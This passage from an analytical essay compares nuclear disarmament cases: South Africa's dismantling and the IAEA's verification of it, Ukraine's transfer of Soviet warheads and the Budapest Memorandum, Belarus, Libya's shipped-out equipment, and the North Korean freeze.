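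The work took place at Circle, Armscor's weapons plant, about 15 km from the AEC's headquarters at Pelindaba. Technicians melted the uranium, recast it as ingots and sent it to Pelindaba at night. Armscor at first posted guards along the road, but withdrew them after local residents began to ask questions. Once the uranium had gone, workers removed walls at Circle and broke up the concrete floor to get rid of radioactive traces. The Nuclear Weapon Archive indirectly quotes an Armscor official as saying they wanted the room clean enough to plausibly deny that the programme had ever existed. The dismantling was thorough partly because some of those doing it expected to keep the programme secret for ever.

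South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. The last of the uranium from the weapons reached the AEC on the night of 5–6 September, and the safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 16 September. De Klerk later told parliament that the dismantling had finished before South Africa joined. Stumpf says more carefully that it was "essentially complete" by the end of June. For about eight weeks, South Africa was legally a non-nuclear-weapon state while its arms company still held some of this uranium.

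The government told the IAEA about the uranium in October 1991 but not about the weapons it came from. Stumpf argues that the government did not have to disclose the weapons, because the treaty applies only from the date of accession. In 1992, when inspectors were already visiting the country every month, officials began to destroy the remaining components, design drawings and photographs. They had shredded most of the classified papers by 24 March 1993, when de Klerk announced to parliament that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Officials destroyed the last documents on nuclear policy that day.

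South Africa does not fit a single level on the VERTIC scale, because it closed its enrichment plants, as level four requires, but did not take the level-three step of destroying its highly enriched uranium.

### Checking that the declaration was complete

Inspectors find it much harder to establish that a government has hidden nothing than to weigh what it shows them. In South Africa, the most dangerous thing the government could have hidden was a few dozen kilograms of uranium, so from November 1991 an IAEA team tried to reconstruct how much the Y plant had made since the 1970s.

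One method was to balance the uranium-235. An enrichment plant does not create any of this isotope but only moves it about, so the following should hold:

*uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched products + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses*

If a government had secretly removed some highly enriched uranium, the right-hand side would be too small. But the amount missing would be a small difference between large numbers. Stumpf explains that the depleted uranium, which filled more than 270 cylinders, contained far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium. The operators had regarded it as nearly worthless, so they had neither mixed the contents of each cylinder evenly nor measured them accurately. If the cylinders held 1,000 kg of uranium-235, a 5% measurement error would be 50 kg, about as much as one South African weapon contained.

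The team's first calculations, which the IAEA reported in September 1992, showed apparent discrepancies at both the Y plant and a larger plant that made power-station fuel. After four more visits and long discussions with AEC staff about particular periods of operation, the team had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the Y plant.

The other method was to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. A runaway chemical reaction stopped the Y plant in August 1979, and it delivered no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. For part of 1986 it made power-station fuel instead. A government hiding material might have invented or exaggerated such interruptions, so the team examined thousands of operating records, including those from the shutdowns. It also studied technical reports on how much uranium the plant's unusual process lost through chemical reactions.

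This check complements the balance because careless measurement of the depleted uranium would distort the balance but not the number of days the plant had run. Both methods relied on South African records, however, and a state that had planned a deception years ahead could have falsified them consistently. The team's best protection was the volume of records, since it would be very hard to forge thousands of routine documents without contradictions.

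After de Klerk's speech the IAEA also examined the weapons programme. Teams of about 12 people made three main visits between April and August 1993, interviewed staff and toured the sites. They compared the logbooks that recorded how Armscor had built each weapon with handwritten lists from the dismantling, and matched serial numbers on surviving parts. They also audited transfers between the AEC and Armscor, and concluded that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons. In July inspectors watched Armscor fill the two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with concrete.

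Kelley says the visits began tensely, because most of the team had come from Iraq and expected to be lied to, but that the two sides were cooperating within a day or two. South Africa let the team into every facility it asked to see, but set two limits in advance. Inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers, who might face prosecution for breaking sanctions, or ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons.

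### What the IAEA did and did not find

The IAEA's conclusions of September 1993 were cautious. The agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the Y plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. It had no information suggesting undeclared facilities, but it did not claim that there were none. It had not yet resolved the discrepancy at the larger plant, which it gave lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

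South African officials and later writers tend to describe this more strongly. Stumpf calls the response of the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its members, a "positive verdict". In the resolution, however, the members only took note of the report and asked South Africa to continue its policy of full transparency. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the agency declared in late 1994 that it had verified the dismantling of the weapons facilities. The declaration covered known buildings and equipment and did not rule out hidden material.

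According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA did not reach its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", for South Africa until its statement for 2010. That was almost two decades after the first inspections, even though South Africa was one of the most cooperative countries the agency had ever investigated. Another state is therefore unlikely to be able to prove its innocence in a few months.

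### What happened to the records

Shredding the programme's documents made it harder for South Africa to return to nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to repeat calculations, redraw components and rediscover which parts had failed and what caused the 1982 defect. The shredding also deprived inspectors of evidence about the weapons. They found no records of the dismantling of the first device, which South Africa had built for a possible underground test, or of the experimental models. They also could not trace the natural and depleted uranium used in the programme, because staff had treated it as ordinary metal and kept no account of it. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, much of the information about South Africa's collaboration with Israel is probably lost.

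These two aims conflict only partly, because different records serve different purposes. A drawing of a uranium core helps someone build a weapon, while a log of a plant's operating hours mainly helps someone count its output. South Africa destroyed most of the drawings but kept the Y plant's logs and gave the IAEA thousands of copies, which is why the investigation of the uranium went better than the investigation of the weapons. The government could have done better by letting inspectors compare the design papers with the components before it destroyed either, but it would have had to reveal the programme in 1991 instead of 1993.

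The IAEA recommended that South Africa keep the remaining archive for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroy it. It considered a part destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, recognise what it was for, or restore it more quickly or cheaply than they could design and build a new one. Under the last test, irreversibility depends on how restoring a part compares in time and cost with replacing it. Cliff and colleagues applied the same idea to whole arsenals 18 years later.

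The IAEA then lost most of its own records of the investigation. Its rules do not allow staff to learn nuclear weapon design on the job, so only an employee with security clearance from a nuclear-weapon state could examine the designs. Kelley was the only such employee, although a Russian contractor helped during the June visit. As a US citizen with that clearance, Kelley could not share design details with the agency and gave its director general only a summary. The agency also withheld the team's reports and photographs from its member states, so no government had a set. By 2004 staff could find almost none of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed those the next year. Anyone rechecking the weapons side of the investigation now has to rely heavily on Kelley's memory.

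### The uranium that remained

When inspectors arrived in 1991, they found about 400 kg of weapons-usable highly enriched uranium at Pelindaba. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, roughly 100 kg was enriched to about 80% and the rest to between 90% and 95%. The total is close to the 385 kg needed for the country's seven weapons at 55 kg each.

The stock has probably shrunk since then, but published accounts are vague about by how much. The AEC said it would start diluting some highly enriched uranium in September 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* reports that South Africa converted the SAFARI reactor to low-enriched fuel in 2008 and later began to make medical isotopes with low-enriched uranium too. Fuelling the reactor and making isotopes had presumably used up some of the old stock. South Africa also sent 6.3 kg of highly enriched spent fuel to the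 United States in 2011, but that uranium had originally come from the United States, not from the weapons.

NTI still describes the remaining stock as large but gives no number, so the firmest figure is the 400 kg from 1991, which is best treated as an upper limit. At 55 kg per weapon, that is enough for seven weapons of the old design. If South Africa has since used half, it has enough for three or four. It would have had to dispose of more than 85% to have too little for one, which is hard to reconcile with NTI's description. An implosion weapon would need less uranium, so a more skilled team could make more weapons from the same stock.

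South Africa has kept the uranium deliberately. A shorter NTI summary cites a 2015 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, whose title states that South Africa had rebuffed repeated US demands to give up the material. The stock is under IAEA safeguards, and the NPT does not forbid non-nuclear-weapon states from owning highly enriched uranium for civilian purposes.

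As long as South Africa has enough fissile material for one weapon, its breakout time is effectively zero, compared with two months for Marland, the imaginary state with a centrifuge plant. Its reconstitution time would be longer because Armscor's workshops are gone. Armscor's original schedule gives a rough idea of the delay. It built Circle during 1980, opened it in May 1981 and completed the first prototype there in December 1982, just under three years after construction began. A new team would lack the old drawings and most of the old staff, but would have better machine tools and would know that the design can work. It seems plausible that South Africa could build a crude device within one to three years. Armscor took about five more years to make its device safe enough to store and carry on an aircraft.

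The uranium is also a target for thieves. In November 2007 four armed men broke into Pelindaba, entered a control room and shot a worker, while a second group tried to enter another part of the site. They took no uranium, and the police had arrested nobody by the time of NTI's account.

### The plants and the people

South Africa cannot easily make more highly enriched uranium. It dismantled the Y plant under IAEA supervision, and in March 1995 it closed the larger plant, whose fuel cost too much in an oversupplied world market. South Africa had begun building the Y plant in 1971 and did not have enough material for a weapon until late 1979. It also experimented with centrifuge and laser enrichment, and its nuclear industry has lobbied the government to resume enrichment. A new commercial plant could be lawful and under safeguards and would still restore much of the enrichment capability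 South Africa lost when the Y plant closed.

The specialists kept their knowledge after the programme closed. Kelley was most struck by Somchem, an ammunition factory near Cape Town where engineers had tested early parts of the weapon in the 1970s. Inspectors had concentrated on sites near Pretoria, but Kelley judged that in 1993 Somchem had the explosives facilities, measuring equipment, computer codes and experienced staff to support a new implosion programme quickly. That assessment is now more than 30 years old, and an engineer who was 30 in 1985 would be 71 in 2026.

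Some South African expertise contributed to nuclear programmes abroad. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge technology from the Netherlands, used it to build Pakistan's enrichment programme and then sold it to other countries through a network of private suppliers. NTI reports that a South African firm, Krisch Engineering, provided nuclear equipment to Pakistan from 1986 to 1995. Between 1999 and 2003, Krisch and another South African company, Tradefin, supplied centrifuge equipment for Libya's weapons programme. South African investigators exposed the trade in 2004, and the authorities prosecuted some of those involved.

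The connection with the former weapons programme is less certain. Kelley notes that in 1993 staff at Circle were making samarium–cobalt magnets of a size and strength suited to centrifuges. He thinks this work may have helped Khan's network, but does not claim to have proved it. The Pakistani contract also began while South Africa was still building its own weapons, so disarmament cannot have caused the whole trade. Still, de Klerk's decision to give up the state's arsenal did not stop private engineers from selling what they knew how to make. Companies exported weapons-related equipment from South Africa for years after parliament made it a crime, in 1993, for any citizen to help develop nuclear weapons.

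### Politics and physics

Physical obstacles now limit the number of weapons South Africa could build more than its ability to build one. Without a new enrichment plant, it could make perhaps three to seven gun-type weapons before running out of uranium, but its original arsenal was no larger than that.

The renunciation therefore rests mainly on politics. South Africa has promised not to build nuclear weapons under the NPT, the Treaty of Pelindaba (which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone) and, since 2019, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. A future government could leave these treaties, though it would lose much of the diplomatic standing that South Africa gained by disarming. Safeguards add a risk of detection, since inspectors know about the stock and would probably notice if a large part of it disappeared, giving them reason to raise the alarm before a weapon was ready.

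Political support for the decision has lasted partly because South Africa gave up little military advantage. The threat had gone. The armed forces had never shown much enthusiasm for the weapons and did not object to losing them. Stumpf, who supervised the dismantling, says that real non-proliferation needs a fundamental political decision by a country's leaders and that technical decisions will probably not achieve it. He also thinks that states give up the bomb when the threat that led them to build it disappears. If he is right, the most serious test of South Africa's renunciation would be a new threat of the same kind, which the country has not yet faced.

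## Ukraine: inherited warheads handed to Russia

Unlike South Africa, Ukraine has faced a serious military threat since it disarmed. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, which it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Russia took the warheads and promised to respect Ukraine's borders. It then seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Many Ukrainians now regard the agreement as a blunder. But Ukraine never fully controlled the weapons, which makes the case harder to judge.

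### The arsenal of 1991

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its long-range ("strategic") nuclear weapons were in four of the new countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer (2011), who worked on the problem as an American diplomat, counts 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukrainian silos: 130 SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 newer SS-24s with ten each, or 1,240 warheads. Ukraine also had 44 bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles. It had about 1,900 strategic warheads in all, more than Britain, France and China had combined, plus some 2,500 shorter-range "tactical" ones.

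Other counts differ, partly because sources disagree on the number of cruise missiles. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) gives 588. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), a study based on Ukrainian and American archives and on interviews, gives 1,068.

### Location, ownership, custody and launch

People who speak of "Ukraine's nuclear weapons" often fail to distinguish between where the weapons were, who legally owned them, who guarded them, and who could fire them.

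The warheads were indisputably in Ukraine, but their ownership was contested. Ukraine's parliament voted in 1991 to take ownership of all Soviet assets on Ukrainian territory. In December 1992 the foreign ministry told embassies in Kyiv that Ukraine, as an equal successor to the Soviet Union, had "undeniable rights" to become a nuclear state, although it still intended to disarm. Russia saw this as a bid for nuclear weapons. The United States had already decided that the Soviet Union should have only one nuclear successor. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, President Leonid Kravchuk took ownership to mean only that Ukraine was entitled to payment and security guarantees if it gave the weapons up. Ukraine never declared itself a nuclear-weapon state.

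Custody passed gradually to Ukraine. In April 1992 Kravchuk claimed "administrative" control of the strategic forces in Ukraine, which covered everything except command of the weapons. *Budapest Memorandum at 25* (Budjeryn and Bunn, 2020) reports that by mid-1993 many missile units had sworn loyalty to Ukraine, including some that physically held warheads.

Moscow kept the ability to launch the weapons. Under agreements among the former Soviet republics in December 1991, launch authority belonged to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the joint forces, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov. They were supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan first, over a special telephone line. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance* describes this as a right of veto, but Ukraine had no equipment that could block a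 launch. Yeltsin also may not have intended to respect the veto. In January 1992, Kazakhstan's president told France's foreign minister that Yeltsin had secretly decreed he could skip the consultation in an emergency.

Kravchuk tried to gain some control over launches through a procedure in which he and the general commanding the missile army in Ukraine would exchange codes. This would work only if the general chose to telephone him after receiving an order from Moscow. Ukraine was therefore guarding weapons it could neither fire nor reliably stop Russia from firing. If Russia did fire them, other countries might retaliate against Ukraine.

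### Whether Ukraine could have taken control

An article in Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news outlet, disputes a common reply to Ukrainian regrets, that the warheads were useless without Moscow's codes. It reports that Ukraine could have gained full operational control within 12 to 18 months, but attributes this only to unnamed "Western analysts". Most of the article summarises archival research by George Bogden of Columbia Law School. His main technical evidence is a memo by James Woolsey, later head of the CIA, that described Ukraine's military industry as "capable of supporting a nuclear-armed state". The memo is evidence about Ukraine's factories, but it does not show how long Ukraine would have needed to take over the launch system.

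Better-documented estimates are similar, however. Sinovets and Budjeryn give a range of six to 18 months, citing 1993 studies by Martin DeWing and William Kincade. While Ukraine was still resisting disarmament, TIME reported that Russian officials expected it to need six months to a year. The Russians had reason to exaggerate, since an alarming estimate would encourage Washington to press Kyiv harder. Sinovets and Budjeryn have the same doubt about claims that Russian and American officials detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the control system in 1993. Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of Ukraine's General Staff, told them that nobody ever asked his staff to study how to take control.

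The estimate of about a year seems plausible for a country whose own factories had made some of the control equipment, but nobody tested it. It measures only how long Ukraine would have needed before it could use the finished warheads it was guarding, so it differs from breakout or reconstitution time.

Launch control would not have been enough to deter Russia. The Soviet Union had built the missiles to reach the United States, and the SS-24 could not hit anything nearer than 2,700 km, which ruled out the European part of Russia. In the Arms Control Today interview *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Mariana Budjeryn says that the missiles' ranges would have prevented Ukraine from deterring Russia with the weapons it had. This goes further than her own paper with Sinovets, which notes that the Soviet military had tested the older SS-19 at about 1,000 km,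 roughly the distance from western Ukraine to Moscow. But the SS-19 used toxic, corrosive fuel, and its service life was due to end in 1998. The cruise missiles, launched from bombers, could also have reached western Russia, and Euromaidan Press considers them the strongest deterrent Ukraine had.

### What Ukraine could make for itself

Unlike South Africa, which could make its own weapons, Ukraine had thousands of warheads but no plant to make replacements. Sinovets and Budjeryn's inventory shows how uneven Ukraine's industry was.

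| Part of a nuclear force | What Ukraine had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Material in the warheads, nearly 300 kg of other highly enriched uranium, uranium mines, 15 power reactors | Enrichment and reprocessing plants |
| Warheads | Possibly a Soviet design, according to unconfirmed reports | Factories to make warheads, and independent means of servicing them |
| Delivery | A missile factory and design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk (now Dnipro), a guidance-system maker in Kharkiv, 44 bombers | A missile test site and early-warning satellites |
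| People | Missile engineers and two leading physics institutes | Specialists in nuclear strategy, most of whom were in Moscow |

In 1993, as Ukraine's economy was collapsing, its space agency studied what it would take to fill some of the gaps. It concluded that the country could develop its own guidance system for the SS-24 and build a centrifuge plant and a warhead factory for about $3 billion. *Denuclearization Again* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) reports that the enrichment part would have taken five to seven years. The foreign ministry estimated that the existing warheads would expire in five to ten years, after which reprocessing their material would cost $400–500 million a year.

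Until then Ukraine would have depended on Russia to keep the warheads safe. *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn 2018) introduces Ukrainian documents that show how much this worried the government, because Russia could withhold servicing to put pressure on Kyiv. Kravchuk warned that Ukraine could become a hostage of its own missiles. Ukraine could have retaliated by delaying work on the Russian missiles serviced at the Dnipropetrovsk factory, but that would have inconvenienced Russia, while a neglected warhead might have caused an accident in Ukraine.

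### From a declaration to a bargain

In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, its parliament declared that the country would become neutral and would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. Politicians also saw the arsenal as a tie to Moscow, because its command lines ran there. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote the non-nuclear clause, later explained, "By being a nuclear power we could not have full independence."

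In early 1992, disputes with Russia over Crimea and over how to divide the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, which was based there, made the Ukrainian government more cautious. Kravchuk stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia in February, complaining that Ukraine could not check whether the Russians were destroying them. He resumed in April after Yeltsin agreed to let Ukrainian observers verify the destruction, and the last tactical weapons left before the July deadline.

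On 21 May 1992 Russia's parliament declared that the Soviet transfer of Crimea to Ukraine in 1954 had been illegal. Two days later Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made it a party to START and committed it to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Ukraine's parliament ratified START in November 1993, but with conditions. Ukraine would at first eliminate only 36% of the missiles and 42% of the warheads, and eliminating the rest would depend on security guarantees and compensation.

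According to Pifer, Ukraine wanted protection for its sovereignty, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling missiles and bombers, and acceptable arrangements for the work. Kravchuk and Yeltsin thought they had settled these points in September 1993, but their deal collapsed almost at once, and the United States stepped in to mediate. On 14 January 1994 Kravchuk, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia in return for security assurances, American money for the dismantling, and the value of the uranium in the form of fuel for its power stations.

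Russia was to supply the fuel from diluted weapons uranium but was short of cash, so American officials arranged an advance payment under the 1993 uranium purchase agreement. Budjeryn argues that by compensating Ukraine, Russia and the United States also recognised that the warheads were Ukraine's to give up. Ukraine thus won much of the argument about who owned them.

### The Budapest Memorandum

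Ukraine's parliament dropped its conditions for START in February 1994 but wanted firmer assurances before the country joined the NPT. The result was the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), which Ukraine, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed in Budapest on 5 December. Belarus and Kazakhstan received parallel documents.

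In the first of the Budapest Memorandum's six points, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirm their commitment "to respect the independence and sovereignty and the existing borders of Ukraine". They also reaffirm their obligation to "refrain from the threat or use of force" against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter, and their commitment to refrain from economic coercion. They undertake not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacks them or their allies in association with a nuclear-weapon state.

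Only the remaining two points address breaches of these promises. If Ukraine suffers or is threatened with aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", the three powers will seek immediate action from the UN Security Council, where each of them has a veto. If any question arises about the commitments, all four countries will consult. A conventional invasion of any size therefore obliges them only to consult. The text sets no penalty for a country that breaks its commitments and requires no country to send Ukraine weapons or troops.

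Even these promises were mostly old. As Budjeryn says, the drafters took them from the UN Charter, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and the general assurances given to non-nuclear members of the NPT, and only the duty to consult was new. Ukraine had pressed for legally binding guarantees, but the United States did not want new security commitments. The equally authentic Russian and Ukrainian versions of the memorandum use a word in their titles that normally translates as "guarantees". This may have made the document easier to defend in Kyiv, but the promises are the same in all three languages.

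Ukraine's leaders knew they had not received what they asked for. According to Euromaidan Press, President Leonid Kuchma, Kravchuk's successor, said soon after signing, "If tomorrow Russia goes into Crimea, no one will raise an eyebrow." American officials had the same worry. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, had asked his superior what the United States would do if Russia invaded Ukraine.

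### A transfer that Ukraine could not undo

The last warheads had left Ukraine by 1 June 1996. The United States paid to dismantle the missiles and bombers and to house officers who had lost their jobs. Ukraine eliminated its last missile silo in 2001. It could not get the warheads back from Russia, and to build new ones it would have needed plants it had never had. Handing over the warheads was therefore much harder for Ukraine to reverse than dismantling them at home and keeping the uranium would have been.

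Russia, by contrast, had to keep its promise about borders indefinitely and could break it on any day. The two sides could exchange fuel, money and warheads in stages, so each could stop if the other did, as Kravchuk had shown when he halted the transfer of tactical weapons in 1992. Respect for a border could not be delivered in stages, and once the last warhead had gone, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke its promise. Anyone who makes a permanent concession in return for an AI leader's promise of restraint could end up in the same position.

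Russia kept the main promise for almost 18 years after the last shipment. When its troops moved into Crimea in 2014, Ukraine, Britain and the United States called the consultation that the memorandum provides for. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in Paris when it was held there on 5 March but did not attend. Later that month Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea and annexed the peninsula. The Russian foreign ministry argued that it had given the assurances to Ukraine's legitimate government, not to "the forces that came to power following the coup d'etat". But the promises in the memorandum were made to Ukraine as a country, with no exception for a change of government. Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.

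Budjeryn and Bunn conclude that Britain and the United States fulfilled the letter of the memorandum in 2014, which shows how little it required of them. Budjeryn thinks they could have done more with it. The two countries later gave Ukraine a great deal of military aid but did not present it as owed to Ukraine for disarming. Doing so might have reassured other countries considering a similar bargain, though by then the memorandum had already failed to deter Russia.

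The assurances still had some value. Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary-general of NATO, argues that they gave Ukraine two decades of peaceful development, but that Ukraine did not use the time well enough to reform its politics and defences. It is hard to know how much of that peace was due to the memorandum and how much to Russia's weakness in the 1990s and its influence in Kyiv afterwards.

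### Whether keeping the weapons was a real option

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine would and should keep a nuclear deterrent. He wrote that it could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional weapons and that no other country would offer it a meaningful guarantee. Steven Miller of Harvard argued the opposite in the same issue. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, an organisation gave Ukrainian members of parliament translations of both articles, and the next day they asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

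Mearsheimer was right about the guarantee and, eventually, about the war, but wrong to expect Ukraine to keep the weapons. Sinovets and Budjeryn think this is because few Ukrainian leaders saw nuclear weapons as a deterrent at all. Kravchuk could not imagine ordering a launch. Even Yuriy Kostenko, who led the faction that wanted to delay disarmament, says he wanted to keep the SS-24s only for the rest of their service life. The one prominent advocate of a deterrent, General Volodymyr Tolubko, proposed to operate it jointly with Russia. Some of this evidence comes from interviews that politicians gave about their own decisions more than 20 years later, and many records are still classified. There may have been more interest in a deterrent than they now admit.

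Bogden's documents support Mearsheimer's side. In April 1993 Georgia's leader Eduard Shevardnadze, a former Soviet foreign minister, told Kravchuk that even one nuclear missile would protect Ukraine's independence. A White House official, David Gompert, acknowledged in March 1992 that a small Ukrainian deterrent might usefully check Russian power. But his memo was titled "We must be adamant about de-nuclearizing Ukraine", which suggests he was listing objections to a policy he supported.

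Budjeryn thinks disarming was the right decision. She and Bunn point out that people who regret it tend to assume that keeping the warheads would have changed nothing else. The United States and Europe would have withheld economic aid and treated Ukraine as an outcast. Ukraine depended on Russia for the fuel for its nuclear power stations, which produced about 30% of its energy. Russia might also have sabotaged the programme or used force to stop it. Budjeryn and Bunn consider it very possible that Ukraine would have lost its independence.

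If Ukraine had needed 12 to 18 months to take control of the warheads, as estimated, Russia would have had that long to act against a neighbour that was openly becoming a nuclear power but could not yet fire a weapon. Ukraine's foreign ministry also estimated that the inherited warheads would expire between about 1998 and 2003, more than a decade before Russia seized Crimea. To have a deterrent in 2014, Ukraine would have needed new warheads, and therefore an enrichment plant and a warhead factory. In 1993 it could barely afford to study building them.

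Ukraine could therefore probably have kept some of the weapons for a few years, at great risk, but not long enough to still have them when Russia invaded. A better criticism of the bargain is that Ukraine might have obtained more in exchange for the weapons, such as an agreed list of penalties and military aid if Russia attacked. Budjeryn doubts that Ukraine could have achieved this, because it was negotiating with two nuclear powers and had little leverage over either.

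### The debate about a new weapon

Support for a Ukrainian bomb rose after the first invasion. In a 2014 survey, 49.3% of Ukrainians wanted to restore the country's nuclear status. Sinovets and Budjeryn give the previous high as 33%, in 1994. Euromaidan Press, however, cites a 1993 poll in which 45.3% preferred nuclear status, so the rise may have been smaller. Members of parliament proposed leaving the NPT, but Ukraine is still a party to it.

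President Volodymyr Zelensky revived the argument in October 2024, when he said that Ukraine would have either nuclear weapons or membership of an effective alliance, and that he knew of none except NATO. After foreign governments expressed alarm, he said that Ukraine had no plans to build a bomb and that he had been talking about the need for NATO membership. He returned to the subject in February 2025, when he asked in an interview with the British broadcaster Piers Morgan what Ukraine would receive instead if NATO membership took years.

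In the Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024), the historian Anton Liagusha wants Ukraine to develop nuclear weapons and sees little reason to fear escalation in a country already fighting for survival. Fabian Hoffmann, a defence researcher at the University of Oslo, points out that Ukraine still has no plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium and would need "months, if not years" to build one. IAEA inspectors track its nuclear material, so Ukraine could not work in secret, and Russia would have every incentive to strike first. Liviu Horovitz, a specialist in nuclear deterrence, thinks an arsenal would probably have helped Ukraine against Russia but sees no way to acquire one in the short term.

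Hoffmann's objection is persuasive. Ukraine kept its scientists and reactors but sent the last of its highly enriched uranium to Russia in 2012, so it would have to make or separate fissile material before it could build a weapon. As in 1993, it would be vulnerable in the meantime, and Russian missiles are already striking its territory.

### Belarus

Belarus gave up its inherited weapons with much less argument. It had 81 mobile missiles, each with one warhead. It ratified START in February 1993 and joined the NPT later that year. Alexander Lukashenko, who became president in 1994, hinted that he might keep some of the missiles, but nobody in Russia or the West took this very seriously. The last missiles left for Russia by the end of 1996.

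Lukashenko later reversed the policy. In February 2022, days after Russian troops entered Ukraine, some of them from Belarus, his government held a referendum that removed from the constitution the commitment to a nuclear-free Belarus. In March 2023 President Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and in June he said that the first warheads had arrived.

Russia says it keeps control of the warheads in Belarus, so Belarus has not become a nuclear-armed state. The arrangement resembles Ukraine's in 1992, with the weapons in one country and the power to fire them in another, except that Belarus invited them. The first reported delivery came only about three months after Putin's announcement. Ukraine had almost no way to undo the transfer of its old Soviet warheads to Russia, but Belarus could host nuclear weapons again as soon as Russia agreed to bring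 them.

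## Libya, North Korea and Iran: programmes removed, disabled or limited

Ukraine and Belarus handed over finished, Soviet-made warheads, whereas Libya and Iran negotiated before either had a weapon, and North Korea negotiated both before and after its first test. Libya shipped its equipment abroad. North Korea shut down and later disabled its plants but left them in place, and Iran kept its enrichment industry but accepted limits on its size.

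Libya never revived its programme, North Korea reversed its steps twice, and Iran went far beyond the limits in its nuclear deal after the United States withdrew. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's plants in 2025 and again in 2026. Iran has been subject to both agreement and force, so its case can be used to test the claim that force removes a capability more lastingly.

### Libya: equipment bought and shipped out

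Muammar Gaddafi's government announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. British and American officials had been negotiating with it in secret since March. In October they had diverted a German ship, the *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which also used South African suppliers.

Libya had tried to buy a weapons programme ready-made. The network supplied 20 assembled centrifuges, parts for about 200 more, uranium hexafluoride (the compound that centrifuges process as a gas) and drawings of a nuclear weapon. Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better design, but the parts that arrived did not include the rotors, which spin at very high speed and are the hardest part to make. By the time it gave up the programme, Libya had completed one linked group of nine centrifuges and said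 it had never put uranium through them. Its officials told the IAEA that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the weapon drawings.

The removal was quick. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee, and in March a ship took roughly 1,000 tonnes more, including the remaining centrifuge parts and some long-range missiles. Libya also returned the unused highly enriched fuel from its research reactor to Russia, which had supplied it. The reactor's used fuel took much longer to remove. In late 2009 Gaddafi held up the last shipment for roughly a month because he was unhappy with what Libya had received in return. That shipment contained about 5 kg of highly enriched uranium.

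Libya retained little nuclear capability because it had mastered little of the technology it bought. It revived its programme in 1995, and after eight years of buying equipment it had nine working centrifuges. To start again it would need new suppliers as well as new equipment, because the Khan network collapsed soon after Libya exposed it. Libya did keep a research reactor, some trained staff and more than 2,000 tonnes of natural uranium concentrate. The concentrate would need extensive processing before it could be used in a weapon, but it still needs guarding. In 2023 IAEA inspectors found that about 2.5 tonnes of it was missing from a site in the south, and local forces said soon afterwards that they had recovered it.

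Libya's disarmament is therefore the most lasting of the three cases and also the easiest. A state that designs and builds its own centrifuges would retain far more capability after shipping out the same equipment, because its engineers could make replacements.

Gaddafi's later fate damaged the bargain's reputation. NATO aircraft attacked his forces during the 2011 uprising, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had argued in March that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming in order to attack it. Given its record, Libya probably could not have built a usable weapon by 2011, but governments considering a similar bargain could see that disarming had not protected Gaddafi.

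### North Korea: plants frozen, then disabled

North Korea made its first plutonium in a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and separated it in a reprocessing plant nearby. The Clinton administration considered bombing the site in 1994 but negotiated the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant and to stop building two much larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and arranged for an international consortium to build two power reactors less suited to making weapons plutonium.

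The freeze left North Korea's plants and used fuel in place. IAEA inspectors put seals and cameras on the plants, and technicians at Yongbyon packed about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several weapons, into canisters. Under the agreement, the rods would leave the country only as work on the new power reactors advanced, and that work never got far enough for them to be removed.

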